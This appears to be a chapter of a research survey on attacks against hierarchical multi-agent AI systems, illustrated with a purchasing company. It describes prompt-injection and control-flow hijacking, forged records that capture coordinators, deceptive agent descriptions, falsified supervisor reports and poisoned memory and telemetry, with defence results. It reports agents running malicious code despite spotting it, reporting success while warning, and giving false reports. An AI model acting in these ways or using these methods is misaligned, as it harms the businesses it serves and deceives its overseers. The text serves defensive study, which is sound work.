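Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested this by asking models to run a program that gives an attacker control of the computer, a request every model should refuse. Each model received the request in three ways. In the first, the user made it directly. In the second, it was in a document that the agent looked up while answering a harmless question. In the third, one agent read the document and passed the request to a second agent, which could use the computer's command line and whose job was to carry out other agents' requests.

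In the first version of the paper, 41.2% of the 17 models gave in to the direct request, 52.9% to the document and 82.4% to the other agent. The results are worse in the latest version, which tested 18 models with six prompts and up to three attempts at each. Seventeen models gave in to the direct request, 15 to the document and all 18 to the other agent. The gap between the direct request and the other agent, the striking result of the first version, has shrunk to one model.

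The evidence that models will do for another agent what they otherwise refuse to do now comes from three models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 refused the request when it came from a document, and Llama 4 refused it from both a document and the user. All three complied when another agent asked. A model counted as complying if it did so at least once in as many as 18 attempts, so 18 out of 18 is the number of models that can fail, not a 100% failure rate. Still, the most effective prompt worked on every model in the two-agent setting, while the best prompt placed in a document had a success rate of 78%.

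Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people or documents, but their experiment allows another reading. In the first two routes, the command came with text pressuring the model to obey, which is itself a warning sign. In the agent route, the first agent passed on only the command. The second agent's role was also to follow such instructions, and its standing instructions covered security only in general terms. So the three models may have complied because the suspicious text was gone, rather than because they trusted the sender more. The purchasing company should worry in either case, because its coordinator has the trusted role and also decides what to leave out of the messages it passes on.

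Five of the models that complied with the direct request ran the program even though they had identified the request as malicious.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more reliably. Better training helps most where the harm is visible in the request. A payment agent might well refuse to empty the company's account into an unknown one, but it has no reason to refuse a $4,200 payment to a supplier on the approved list. A more careful model with the same information would pay too. Anthropic reports that the operators in the espionage campaign got past Claude's safety training by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences. The sustained activity, which no single sub-agent could see, eventually triggered detection.

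A worker's refusal stops a compromised coordinator only if someone else hears about it. Suppose a worker refuses a bad request nine times out of ten, and the coordinator keeps rewording the request and trying again. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real attempts are not independent, because a worker that objects to the substance of a request will object to most versions of it. But a worker that starts each task with a blank context doesn't know it has refused before. The purchasing company has some protection because its supervisor reads what the workers return and could notice a run of refusals, but a monthly report would come too late to stop the payment.

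### What a worker can see

The second premise describes a design choice that builders could change. They could send the payment agent the history of a supplier's record with each payment, and it might then question an account that was an hour old.

This helps only if the payment agent gets the history from the database rather than from the coordinator. A compromised coordinator can leave out the change or invent a phone call that confirmed it. A few well-chosen facts from an independent source, such as the date of the last change to the account, would expose this fraud while adding little to the worker's context. They would not expose a fraud that depended on a different missing fact.

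### What the tools allow

Lupinacci and colleagues also varied the worker's tools. They gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a single tool, meant only for checking whether another computer responds. When a fellow agent passed on the malicious request, none of the three carried it out. Each took only the network address from the request and ignored the rest. All three complied when they had a file-search tool that could also run other programs.

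However, all three models misused the narrow tool when the same request, with its pressing language intact, came from the user or from a document. The tool passed along whatever text the model gave it, so it was narrow only as long as the model used it as intended. Software that accepted only a network address would have prevented this misuse wherever the request came from.

Even a worker that obeys every instruction from a compromised coordinator can't do what its permissions rule out. The third premise is therefore the only one of the three that builders can change without relying on the model's judgement.

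## How workers and outside content take over a coordinator

The purchasing company's coordinator never opens an invoice, an email or a web page from outside. An attacker can still take control of it through its workers, because the coordinator changes its plans based on their reports and usually cannot check them.

Fixing every plan in advance can work as a defence against this where tasks are predictable. But as Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026) explain in *Kaer*, many tasks depend on information that turns up only partway through, and tools fail without warning. A plan that allowed for every worker it might need and every possible failure would hardly restrict anything, so most coordinators replan as reports come in. When the invoice reader calls a scan illegible, the purchasing company's coordinator has no copy of its own to check.

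An attacker who controls such reports can choose the next step of a task, which agents take part, or whose advice the system follows. Each of these choices gives the attacker control over what the system does, which is different from corrupting a fact, such as the amount on an invoice.

### Capturing the next step

Triedman and colleagues call the first of these attacks control-flow hijacking, after the programmer's term for the order in which a program's steps run. They describe a run of the system as an action trace, a list of actions in which the output of each one helps to decide the next. In simplified notation, a normal run in which an agent reads a document d looks like this:

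a₁ → a₂ → … → aₖ(d) → aₖ₊₁ → … → aₙ

If an attacker has written the document, call it d′, the run becomes

a₁ → a₂ → … → aₖ(d′) → b₁ → b₂ → …

where the b's are actions of the attacker's choosing. Everything up to the reading of the document is what the user asked for. The attacker has changed no agent's instructions or permissions, only the arrow that follows the reading.

In the basic case, a file's text contained a false error report. A worker tried to read the file and passed the report to the coordinator as the result. The coordinator believed it and, to get around the supposed error, turned to another worker that had permission to run code. That worker ran the attacker's program. A coordinator that works around reported errors is normally useful, because most such reports are true.

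The researchers tested three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems: AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. They tried three ways of coordinating agents in AutoGen and one in each of the others. When a user's request led the agents to a malicious web page, they ran the attacker's code 45% to 64% of the time, depending on the arrangement and averaged across models. Single combinations of model and arrangement ranged from 2% to 100%. (The range of averages is approximate, since the paper's own per-model figures for AutoGen give simple means of 67% to 77%.)

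Three prompt-injection templates from earlier research succeeded against the same systems at most 1% of the time. GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when the user asked for it directly, yet systems built on GPT-4o ran it in 58% to 90% of the tests with the malicious page. A company that tested each agent only separately could therefore miss the system's vulnerability.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because the templates were older and the researchers had designed the new attack for these systems. The new attack also fits the usual broad definition of prompt injection, since planted text directs an agent. The difference is that the agents took the text for information about the task, and safety training does little to make a model refuse such information.

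A single worker's refusal did not reliably stop the attack either. In one AutoGen run, the worker that writes code refused to produce the malicious program, so the worker that reads files wrote one instead, and a third worker ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding worker recognised the code as malicious and put warnings in it, but reported success to the coordinator, which then ordered the code to be run. These are anecdotes, but they show that a coordinator that treats every setback as a problem to solve can work around a refusal, and that a worker's warnings can fail to reach the coordinator.

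In one of the AutoGen arrangements, the agents took turns in a set order, with no coordinator choosing the next one, and the attack still succeeded 58% of the time. The worker that could run code always got its turn, and it decided what to do based on a history that included the false report. Fixing the order gives little protection if each agent can still choose its own action.

These tests used models from 2024. Mallick and colleagues ran newer ones on 14 tasks that no coordinator could fully plan in advance, with a malicious file-reading worker and 14 possible goals for the attacker. Their undefended system was Magentic-One, one of the three AutoGen arrangements in the earlier study. It blocked 35.0% of attacks when it ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and 47.8% on GPT-5.6 Terra. The attacker was stronger than in the earlier study because it controlled the worker itself and not just a page the worker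 read, but two years of improvement in models had clearly not stopped this kind of attack. Limiting what workers could tell the coordinator helped. In the researchers' own design, a worker can explain a failure only by choosing from a fixed list of reasons, and the system blocked 92.3% of attacks with Sol and 88.0% with Terra.

### Capturing a place in the task

A malicious worker may try to gain a lasting role rather than trigger a single action. For example, the invoice reader might persuade the coordinator to consult it before every payment. It still couldn't pay anyone, but it would then see every payment and could advise for or against each one.

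*The Show-Up Attack* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies workers that get themselves included in tasks outside their job. It focuses on systems such as phone assistants, where the coordinator and the workers come from different companies. The maker of a shopping app might want its agent involved in more of the user's tasks to gain data or exposure.

Their test system had one coordinator and nine workers, each with its own field, such as payments, messages or web research. The software gave each worker a fixed set of tools that no agent could change. A worker could join a task outside its field only if the coordinator or another worker chose to involve it. The 188 tasks were everyday requests, about half of which needed more than one worker.

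In each session, the malicious worker sent misleading messages during one task in its own field. The researchers then watched the next two to four tasks. An attack succeeded if the coordinator consulted the malicious worker on a task outside its field or routed the task through it. In the more serious cases, the coordinator handed over the whole task, and the malicious worker acted as a second coordinator, passing the task to the right worker and reporting the result. Without an attack, workers were involved in tasks outside their fields only 0.3% to 1.6% of the time.

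The table shows how six coordinators fared against the same attacker, a worker running Qwen3.8 Flash. In some attacks the worker used only its own messages, and in others it also used other agents to back up its story.

| Coordinator's model | Success, own messages only | Success, with other agents' support | Loss of normal task success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73% | 67% | 11 and 22 |
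| GLM-5.3 | 63% | 62% | 2 and 16 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 58% | 59% | 3 and 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 56% | 51% | 4 and 10 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 39% | 40% | 4 and 16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32% | 33% | 2 and 12 |

GPT-5.6 Sol did even worse against other attackers. Its highest rate was 93%, against a worker running Gemini 3.6 Flash that presented the user's later requests as parts of a task the worker was already handling.

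When the attacker used only its own messages, five of the six coordinators completed nearly as many tasks as before, so a company that tracked only task completion would notice little. The number of tool calls might be a better warning sign. It rose by 4.4 per task when an attack succeeded and by 0.6 when it failed, but nobody has yet tested how reliably this would catch an attacker.

Apparent evidence fooled coordinators more often than a bare claim did. When Gemini 3.6 Flash played every role, a worker that only claimed a wider role succeeded 16% of the time, and forged records of past assignments raised this to 99%. Misleading honest workers into recommending the attacker succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 19% for accomplices who refused to work except through the attacker. The honest workers were all repeating what the attacker had told them, so their recommendations only looked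 independent. A coordinator that could trace each claim to its origin would have found a single source.

A malicious worker's influence on the coordinator can continue after its attacks stop. Zhang and colleagues followed one system running on Qwen3.8 Flash through 100 tasks, with nine attacks, the last at task 63. The malicious worker's share of recent tasks outside its field kept rising, to about 67% near task 80. The software had been copying information from its task summaries into permanent memory, including the attacker's claims. This was a single run, so the exact course matters less than the mechanism. Because the memory is permanent, the coordinator keeps what it remembers about a malicious worker even after that worker is removed.

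The researchers tried two main defences. One was an added instruction telling the coordinator not to trust agents' claims about their own permissions unless the software or the user confirmed them. With GPT-5.6 Sol in every role, this cut the success rate of bare claims from 83% to 26%. It had little effect when the attacker pretended that a task was still in progress, perhaps because such messages don't mention permissions. When the attacker pointed to a web page as evidence, the instruction cut the success rate against Gemini 3.6 Flash from 79% to 16% but made GPT-5.6 Sol slightly more vulnerable.

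The other defence let workers communicate only with the coordinator. This stopped the attacker from handing tasks to other workers, and with GPT-5.6 Sol, pretending that a task was continuing worked 52% of the time instead of 85%. But the attacker could still give advice, and it misled honest workers in more than 85% of cases with both models tested. Giving the models more time to reason did not help consistently, and it made Qwen3.8 Flash more vulnerable to one of the attacks.

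### Influence before the work begins

A worker can affect the coordinator's choices before it has received a single task. Coordinators learn what their workers can do from short descriptions, which an outside provider writes for its own agent. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes*, write the coordinator's plan as

π = p(x, D)

where x is the user's request and D the set of all the workers' descriptions. Since the plan depends on the whole set, one description can change the tasks that every other worker receives.

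The researchers altered only one worker's description and left the request, the coordinator and the workers unchanged. In the worst case, the share of tasks the system solved fell from 84.31% to 37.25%. Other alterations more than doubled the running time or the number of tokens. The worker with the altered description did not need to take part, because honest workers did the damage by carrying out a bad plan. These attacks sabotage or waste work but do not steal anything, so they are less alarming for the purchasing company than a redirected payment. However, they need very little access.

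A crafted description is also hard to spot. Yu and colleagues examined 32,000 descriptions from three public marketplaces and found that at least 23% contained material beyond what the agent does, its inputs, its outputs and what it needs to run. Some of this material addressed the coordinator directly. Their defence filters each description when the worker joins and keeps only those four kinds of information, which restored performance to nearly normal. However, the filter cannot verify that a worker will behave as described.

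### Capturing the decision about whose advice governs

With a second invoice reader, the purchasing company's coordinator could compare two readings. The benefit depends on what the coordinator does when they disagree.

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* introduces TrustFork, a set of tests that measures this. Its 1,890 tasks come from 30 scenarios, such as a malicious add-on or a web page with planted instructions. In each task, a coordinator has four workers. Three serve the user, and the fourth has a risky goal: to ignore danger, carry out the attack, or seek more control. The coordinator can't change any files itself, so all harm passes through a worker it has authorised. The researchers combined eight models with three scaffolding programs, OpenCode, OpenClaw and Pi, to make 16 systems, and collected 27,826 valid runs.

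The main measure is how often the coordinator adopted the risky advice, or let the risky worker act on it, after another worker's evidence contradicted it. The rate averaged 72.0% over the 16 systems and ranged from 48.0% to 100.0%. Another model judged the runs, and it agreed with human experts on this measure in 92.7% of a sample of 96. But the paper lists only 760 runs in which the risky worker kept its authority after a contradiction, so some systems' rates are probably based on few cases.

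In the OpenCode runs where the coordinator had to consult all four workers, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of tasks when one worker recommended something dangerous, but it decided the outcome in only 25.0%. Requiring the coordinator to consult every worker, rather than letting it choose whom to ask, cut the adoption of unsafe advice from 63.8% to 33.5%. But the share of tasks in which the risk spread fell by only five percentage points. The additional workers brought more evidence both for and against the risky answer, and some damage came from workers that acted before the coordinator had compared their answers.

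When the coordinator corrected itself before the first action, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks, compared with 56.5% when it did so later. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases. A second invoice reader would therefore protect the company only if the company held the payment until that reader answered.

### Authority from a name

Coordinators often see each worker labelled with its model name, price class or developer. These labels don't show whether a particular piece of advice is sound. TrustFork tests how the labels influence coordinators by showing true ones in some tasks and false ones in others.

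Coordinators obtained the risky worker's answer in 25.9% of tasks when model families were labeled correctly, and in 74.6% when the labels were reversed so that models from the coordinator's own family swapped places with outsiders. When the names of two models were swapped, coordinators adopted the risky advice in 70.8% of tasks, up from 56.2%. Reversing the labels for strong and cheap models made the coordinator more likely to call the risky worker first (33.9% against 12.3%). Coordinators can thus treat a label like a credential, even though no software has checked it and it grants no permission.

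It is uncertain how much of this is due to the labels alone. In the paper's three side-by-side examples, the set of models behind the workers changed together with the label. In two of them, the risky worker was also in a different place in the list, which could matter if coordinators tend to start at the top. The direction of the effect is plausible, but a cleaner test would change only the label.

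The scaffolding also affected how often a safer answer reached the coordinator, which happened in 65.6% of tasks under OpenCode, 51.3% under Pi and 20.0% under OpenClaw. But the risky worker controlled what was done about equally often under all three, in 20% to 22% of tasks.

### Three defences against misplaced trust

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* also tests three defences, with MiniMax M3 as the only coordinator. The first hides the labels and removes model names from the workers' answers. The second keeps the labels and uses software to confirm that they are true. The third blocks any change to the files until the worker has made a fresh, read-only check. The table shows the harm left at the end of the tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100.

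| Defence | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Labels hidden | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Labels confirmed | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Check before each change | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

None of the defences reduced harm under all three programs. Hiding the labels did best on the wider set of measures, improving 20 of 24 results. With the labels hidden, coordinators noticed risks more often and were more willing to change their minds, but final harm fell only under OpenClaw.

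Confirming workers' model labels increased harm in every setting, though only slightly under OpenClaw. Confirmation protects against a worker that poses as a different model, but a risky worker with a genuine label still passes, and confirming the label may make that worker's advice more convincing.

The compulsory check improved six of eight measures under OpenCode and Pi but only two under OpenClaw. It has an obvious weakness that an attacker could exploit, because the worker making the change also carries out the check. The software confirms that the worker looked at something, but not that it looked at the right thing or drew an honest conclusion. The check also more than doubled the time per task under OpenCode, from 153 to 341 seconds. The defence results do not include the main measure, so it is unknown whether any of the defences would reduce the 72.0%.

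### Whether stronger models help

TrustFork includes a stronger and a cheaper model from each of four companies, which allows a fairly direct comparison. The table lists the stronger model of each pair first.

| Scaffolding | Models compared | Risky advice governed despite contradiction | Harm at the end (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.6%, 75.1% | 20.5, 27.6 |
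| OpenCode | Kimi K3, Kimi K2.6 | 92.0%, 100.0% | 12.6, 13.6 |
| OpenCode | GLM-5.2, GLM-4.7 | 77.0%, 86.1% | 17.9, 34.3 |
| OpenCode | MiniMax M3, MiniMax M2.5 | 77.7%, 76.0% | 17.6, 31.3 |
| OpenClaw | GLM-5.2, GLM-4.7 | 66.7%, 57.7% | 13.4, 36.5 |
| OpenClaw | MiniMax M3, MiniMax M2.5 | 48.0%, 90.9% | 16.7, 42.0 |
| Pi | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.4%, 53.1% | 17.1, 23.9 |
| Pi | MiniMax M3, MiniMax M2.5 | 65.3%, 83.1% | 20.6, 33.2 |

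The stronger model left less harm in all eight pairs, but it was better at giving up contradicted advice in only five. Even the best systems followed such advice about half the time. Kimi K3 left the least harm of all 16 systems but followed contradicted advice in 92.0% of cases, so a low harm score is poor evidence that a coordinator weighs its workers' advice well.

The pattern was nearly the reverse when workers sought a larger role. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had one of the lowest rates of following contradicted advice, was the easiest coordinator to capture when Zhang and colleagues tested all six against the same attacker. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much lighter model, was the hardest. Six models from six companies are too few to show that greater strength makes a coordinator easier to capture, since their training differs in many other ways.

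One possible explanation is that the two tests depend on different abilities. In TrustFork, a coordinator has to judge between conflicting answers, and a better model has an advantage. A worker seeking a larger role can capture a coordinator only if the coordinator remembers a false rule about who handles what and applies it correctly to later, unrelated requests, which a weaker model may fail to do. Triedman and colleagues found a similar pattern in Crew AI. With GPT-4o workers, a malicious file succeeded 68% of the time when the coordinator also ran on GPT-4o and 30% when it ran on the smaller GPT-4o mini. They suggest that more advanced coordinators carry out multi-step attacks more reliably, as they do any other task.

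## How false reports mislead supervisors and management agents

The purchasing company's management agent can follow its instructions correctly and still send money to an attacker. It sets budgets from the supervisor's reports, so an attacker who controls those reports also controls the budgets. This is upward poisoning (not an established term), in which an agent bases a decision on falsified information even though nobody has given an improper order and no agent has exceeded its permissions. Unlike in control-flow hijacking, the steps run in their usual order.

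Limits on permissions do little against this, because the supervisor may send reports and the management agent may act on them.

### Moving a budget without giving an order

Suppose the company buys packaging from two suppliers, Alder and Birch, and Birch belongs to the attacker. Every quarter the management agent divides $200,000 between them, giving 70% to the supplier with the better record of on-time delivery and 30% to the other. Each supplier filled 40 orders last quarter.

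| Report | Alder on time | Birch on time | Alder's budget | Birch's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True figures | 38 of 40 (95%) | 26 of 40 (65%) | $140,000 | $60,000 |
| Figures swapped | 26 of 40 (65%) | 38 of 40 (95%) | $60,000 | $140,000 |
| Last month only | 11 of 13 (85%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | $60,000 | $140,000 |

A compromised supervisor moves $80,000 a quarter to Birch by swapping the two figures. This is a false summary, since the underlying records are intact. The management agent applies its rule correctly, and a more capable model would reach the same result from the same report. The combined total also stays at 64 of 80, so comparing it with the company's overall delivery rate would not reveal the swap.

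The last row shows selective omission. Both of Alder's late deliveries came in the last month, while all of Birch's came earlier, so every figure in the report is true. Checking the figures against the records would expose the omission only if someone also checked which records were missing.

Birch can get the same budget without compromising any agent. If it backdates the notes for 13 of its 14 late deliveries, its on-time record rises to 39 of 40. The invoice reader copies the dates correctly and the supervisor counts them correctly, but the dates on the notes are false.

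Poisoned shared memory has a longer-lasting effect. Suppose the agents keep notes on how they handled past quarters, and an attacker adds a false rule to the notes, such as "Alder's deliveries count as late until the warehouse has inspected them." An honest supervisor may then apply that rule every quarter.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a similar hypothetical case, in which a coding agent chooses software libraries by their reported success rates. An attacker reports failures for the safe libraries and successes for a malicious one, which the agent then starts recommending. The paper suggests watching for a single source that supplies most of the bad results, and for unauthorised changes to the definition of success.

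False reports can arise even without an attacker. In a game described in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one agent knew the true values of squares on a grid and reported them to a second agent, which had no way to check them. The second agent chose a square, and the first then chose from the rest. Each agent was rewarded for both the joint result and its own. The first agent gave false information in 72 of 128 reports, and the second often took an overvalued square and left a better one behind.

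### Why the middle position matters

When a compromised supervisor sends a false report to the management agent, it also indirectly misleads the levels below, because the management agent uses the report to set a budget. The coordinator has no reason to doubt that budget, because it really is from the management agent and the coordinator never sees the report.

The supervisor also controls the obvious way to investigate. If the management agent asks why Alder's deliveries have become so much worse, the question goes to the supervisor, which can invent a reason. A worker that notices the problem would also have to send its warning up through the supervisor. And in systems where the supervisor also reviews workers' output, it can approve bad work or send good work back.

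### How summarising removes the source

An honest supervisor can help an attacker too, because ordinary summarising removes the information that would let a reader judge a claim. One of Birch's misdated delivery notes shows how:

1. The note gives 3 March as the delivery date, and anyone who opens it can see that Birch wrote it.
2. The invoice reader returns an order number and a date. The supervisor now has the date as a result from a trusted worker.
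3. The supervisor compares the date with the deadline and adds the order to Birch's total. The individual date disappears.
4. The management agent reads that Birch delivered 39 of 40 orders on time, and takes this as the supervisor's finding.

No agent added anything false, but the management agent can no longer tell from the number 39 whether the total comes from the company's warehouse or from the supplier.

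*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) calls the result "attribution amnesia". In its example, one agent logs an amount of 500 and its source, but the next agent receives only the 500. Doubts can disappear in the same way. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a neatly filled-in field can hide uncertainty about whether the value is correct. If the invoice reader could not tell a 3 from an 8 on a blurred scan, the total of 39 would not show that uncertainty.

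A summary may also keep a fact but drop the requirement that follows from it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied office tasks with an unmet condition, such as a security review that had to take place before a document left the company. In all 1,296 runs, a reviewing agent correctly identified the problem. When the handoff stated the condition in full, the next agent never took the forbidden action. After simulated compression over several handoffs, 97.2% of the messages had weakened or lost the condition, and the next agent took the forbidden action in 31.9% of runs. The message might still mention the missing approval, but as a caveat rather than as a condition for acting.

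The agents that acted were told to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop for mere caveats. This probably raised the rate of forbidden actions, so the effects of two fixes are more informative than the rate itself. In one set of damaged handoffs, 85.2% of runs ended in a forbidden action. Restoring the full condition reduced this to zero, and telling the agent to check for authorisation reduced it to 1.6% without repairing the handoffs. A correct final action is therefore weak evidence that the report behind it was sound.

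Nobody was attacking these agents, but a compromised supervisor could soften a warning in the same way, and its summary would look like any other.

Reports can also omit evidence that the agents writing them have found. In *APTInvestBench* (2026), a test of 11 models that investigate computer intrusions, the agents collected enough evidence for 44.3% of the attack actions that the available logs could establish, but the records cited in their reports supported only 25.0%. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends keeping identifiers, hashes (digital fingerprints of a record) and labels that point to the original, because storing everything in full is expensive. Such a pointer would let the management agent open Birch's delivery notes, if someone other than the supervisor maintained the pointer.

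### A sound agent with only a report to go on

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested how well strong models cope with a misled worker. They wrote short passages, each with a question that had two possible answers. The passages were fictional, so no model could know the answers from its training. An attacking agent argued to a worker that the wrong answer was correct. The worker then reported its conclusion to an "aggregator", which, like a supervisor, turns reports into a result. The aggregator saw neither the passage nor the attacker's argument.

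Five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took the aggregator's role, with 150 or 180 questions each.

| What the aggregator received | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Report from an honest worker | 0 of 780 |
| Report from a worker under attack | 751 of 780 |
| The same report and the source passage | 0 of 780 |

When a worker was under attack, the error rate ranged from 94.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 98.0% for Claude Sonnet 5. The attacker fooled the worker 757 times, and the aggregator gave the right answer in only six of those cases. Wang and Mannby conclude that the aggregators lacked access to evidence and that their judgement was sound.

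The last row supports this well, because the aggregator still had the false report. The high error rate is less surprising, since an aggregator with a single report about an invented story, and nothing to compare it with, has no basis for any other answer. The 96% therefore doesn't predict how often a supervisor with several sources would fail. The remedy would also take more work in practice than it did here. A short passage is easy to attach, but a management agent that had to read 80 delivery notes would be doing the work that the summary was supposed to save.

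### A careful coordinator with a careless reader

Wang and Mannby found a related weakness in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex. The coordinator had to answer questions using a store of files that held one genuine record and one or more forgeries. A careful reader could spot the forgeries, because each was dated earlier than the record it claimed to correct and lacked the archive number that every genuine record had.

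| Tool and forgery | Coordinator reads the files | Cheaper worker reads them | Equally strong worker reads them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 of 180 | 75 of 180 | 0 of 180 |
| Codex, one forged expert note | 0 of 180 | 44 of 180 | 1 of 180 |

The numbers count false answers given by the whole system. The problem came from cheaper workers, which are often used to save money, rather than from delegation itself. Workers as strong as the coordinator caused almost no errors.

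The Claude Code runs give some evidence that the system erred because reports left out the files' missing provenance. When the coordinator, Claude Opus 5, opened the forged files itself, it noted the missing provenance in all 180 runs. Reports from the cheaper worker, Claude Haiku 4.5, mentioned it in only 96 of 180. The system gave the false answer in 21 of those 96 runs (22%) and in 54 of the other 84 (64%). However, in Claude Code runs with the forged expert note, the difference was small enough to be chance (4 of 55 against 16 of 125). Even when reports mentioned the missing provenance, the 22% error rate was far higher than when the coordinator read the files itself (1 in 180).

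The sender's role also mattered. In a separate test, models accepted a false report in 102 of 120 cases when it arrived as a worker's result, but in 18 of 39 cases when the same text came from a peer.

The paper's title somewhat overstates the result. Haiku 4.5 gave the false answer 136 times out of 180 when it read the five forged documents on its own, so the system with 75 errors was much safer than its weakest agent. A strong reader does not always help either, since one forgery in Codex fooled the coordinator in 172 of 180 runs even when the coordinator read the files itself. The exact counts are somewhat uncertain because repeated tests of the same fact disagreed 13% of the time.

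### What the verifier test can show

Wang and Mannby then tried to prevent these errors, running each arrangement 40 times. One verifier required the worker to quote the original record. Another was sceptical, and its only extra information was that the files might be unreliable. The last column of the table uses Wilson's formula, a standard way to estimate the range of true error rates consistent with a small sample.

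| Arrangement | False answers | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 15 of 40 (37.5%) | 24% to 53% |
| Quotation of the original record required | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 3% to 20% |
| Sceptical verifier | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 0.4% to 13% |
| Coordinator told to read the record itself | 0 of 40 | 0% to 9% |

Forty runs are enough to show that both verifiers helped, because chance would rarely produce a drop from 15 errors to 3 or 1. But they are too few to rank the verifiers, which differed by only two runs (p = 0.63). Reliably distinguishing true error rates of 7.5% and 2.5% would take roughly 300 runs of each. Wang and Mannby write that suspicion alone was sufficient in this test. That may be right, but the data are also consistent with the quotation rule being clearly better or clearly worse than suspicion alone.

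Scepticism could also help here because the forgeries contained visible flaws. A misdated delivery note may have none, in which case only an independent record, such as the warehouse's own receipt, can expose it. The figures also don't measure false alarms, which matter because a verifier that rejected everything would stop every forgery but make the management agent's reports useless.

### False records in IT systems

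Companies also use agents to find and repair faults in their computer systems, a practice known as AIOps. These agents rely on telemetry, the data a system records about its own operation, such as error logs and traffic measurements. Outsiders write parts of this data. For example, a log of failed logins may contain whatever usernames people typed. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) observe in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* that earlier research had nonetheless treated telemetry as trustworthy.

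In one set of experiments, an outsider without special access planted a false explanation of a fault and a harmful repair in the telemetry. The repair was to install software from a malicious source, return to a version with known security flaws, or weaken a security setting. The researchers tested each repair with two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three applications. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 trials.

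On average, the agents adopted the attacker's repair in 90% of trials. The rate was 97% for a social network but 82% for a hotel booking system, where outsiders' text reached the agent only in a garbled form. GPT-4.1 in the more careful agent design still failed 82% of the time. These models are now old. GPT-4.1 was more suspicious than GPT-4o, and newer models may be more suspicious still.

None of the ten standard prompt injections succeeded, even in the setting easiest for the attacker, and the agents recognised about half of those attempts as malicious. The false entries instead offered a cause for the fault the agents were investigating. Two security filters missed all of these false explanations, and a third filter caught 15%.

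The agents often made the false diagnosis more convincing by adding accurate details that the attacker had not supplied, such as the exact version of the server. A supervisor or human engineer who reviewed the diagnosis might approve the repair because of these details.

Pasquini and colleagues propose a defence called AIOpsShield. Before the agent starts work, AIOpsShield sends harmless test text through the application to find out which telemetry fields outsiders can write to. While the agent is running, it replaces the content of those fields with neutral labels, such as "User#12". The same content always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused 50 errors. None of the original attacks succeeded against this defence, and the agent solved ordinary faults in 17 of 36 runs with it, compared with 18 without it.

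The researchers tested the defence against their existing attacks, not new ones designed to get around it. It can also miss a field that the preparation overlooked, and it doesn't help if an attacker compromises one of the agent's tools. More importantly for other hierarchies, it works because an IT agent rarely needs to know what outsiders wrote. But the purchasing company needs the dates and amounts that its suppliers write. It could hide free text in a delivery note, but a false date would still get through.

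Research in 2026 extended the problem to security logs, where attackers write most of the entries that matter. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) recommends assuming that an attacker may have written any text in these logs. Decoys, which are fake resources meant to attract intruders, increase the risk because they give attackers more chances to leave text for the defender's agent to read.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, found that summarising such logs was riskier than classifying them. They added misleading text to 120 malicious log entries and had GPT-4o mini process them. Text that imitated the log's own structure made the model label 17% of the attacks as harmless. When the model had to write a summary, the same kind of text succeeded 96% of the time, or 38% if the model had to choose from fixed forms of output. The unrestricted summaries left the attack out, played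 it down or concluded that no action was necessary, but never explicitly labelled it as harmless, so a monitor that looked only for false labels would have missed nearly all of these failures. The study used one older and fairly weak model, so the gap between the tasks is more informative than the rates.

### Poisoned shared memory

Agents that work together often store records of past tasks to reuse what worked. A false claim in such a record can influence an agent more than the same claim from another agent. In *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, Ahn and Chang (2026) tested teams of three agents, one of them malicious, on multiple-choice questions. During earlier questions, the malicious agent helped the team reach the right answer but added a false claim relevant to a later question. Because the team had succeeded, the software stored the whole discussion. The table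 shows how often the claim changed a right answer to the wrong one the attacker wanted when all agents ran GPT-5.4 nano.

| Questions | Claim made directly | Claim in memory, attacker gone | Claim in memory, attacker present | Attacker present and undetected by an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 18.1% | 60.2% | 79.5% | 45.8% |
| Medical exams | 11.9% | 49.3% | 79.1% | 67.2% |
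| Reasoning problems | 3.6% | 22.9% | 32.5% | 15.7% |

Honest agents usually rejected the false claim when a teammate made it, but some followed it when they found it in a record of past success, even though they had recognised the evidence for the right answer. Ahn and Chang explain that success confirms the team's final answer, not every statement that led to it. The auditor, which reviewed the discussions afterwards, helped least with medical questions, where a false claim is hard to detect without specialist knowledge. A memory system that selected and organised its records reduced the attacker's success rate to between 22% and 40%.

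The attacker knew the later question in advance, an advantage that real attackers may lack. An attacker targeting the purchasing company could have a similar advantage, because the company's management agent asks the same question about the same suppliers every quarter.

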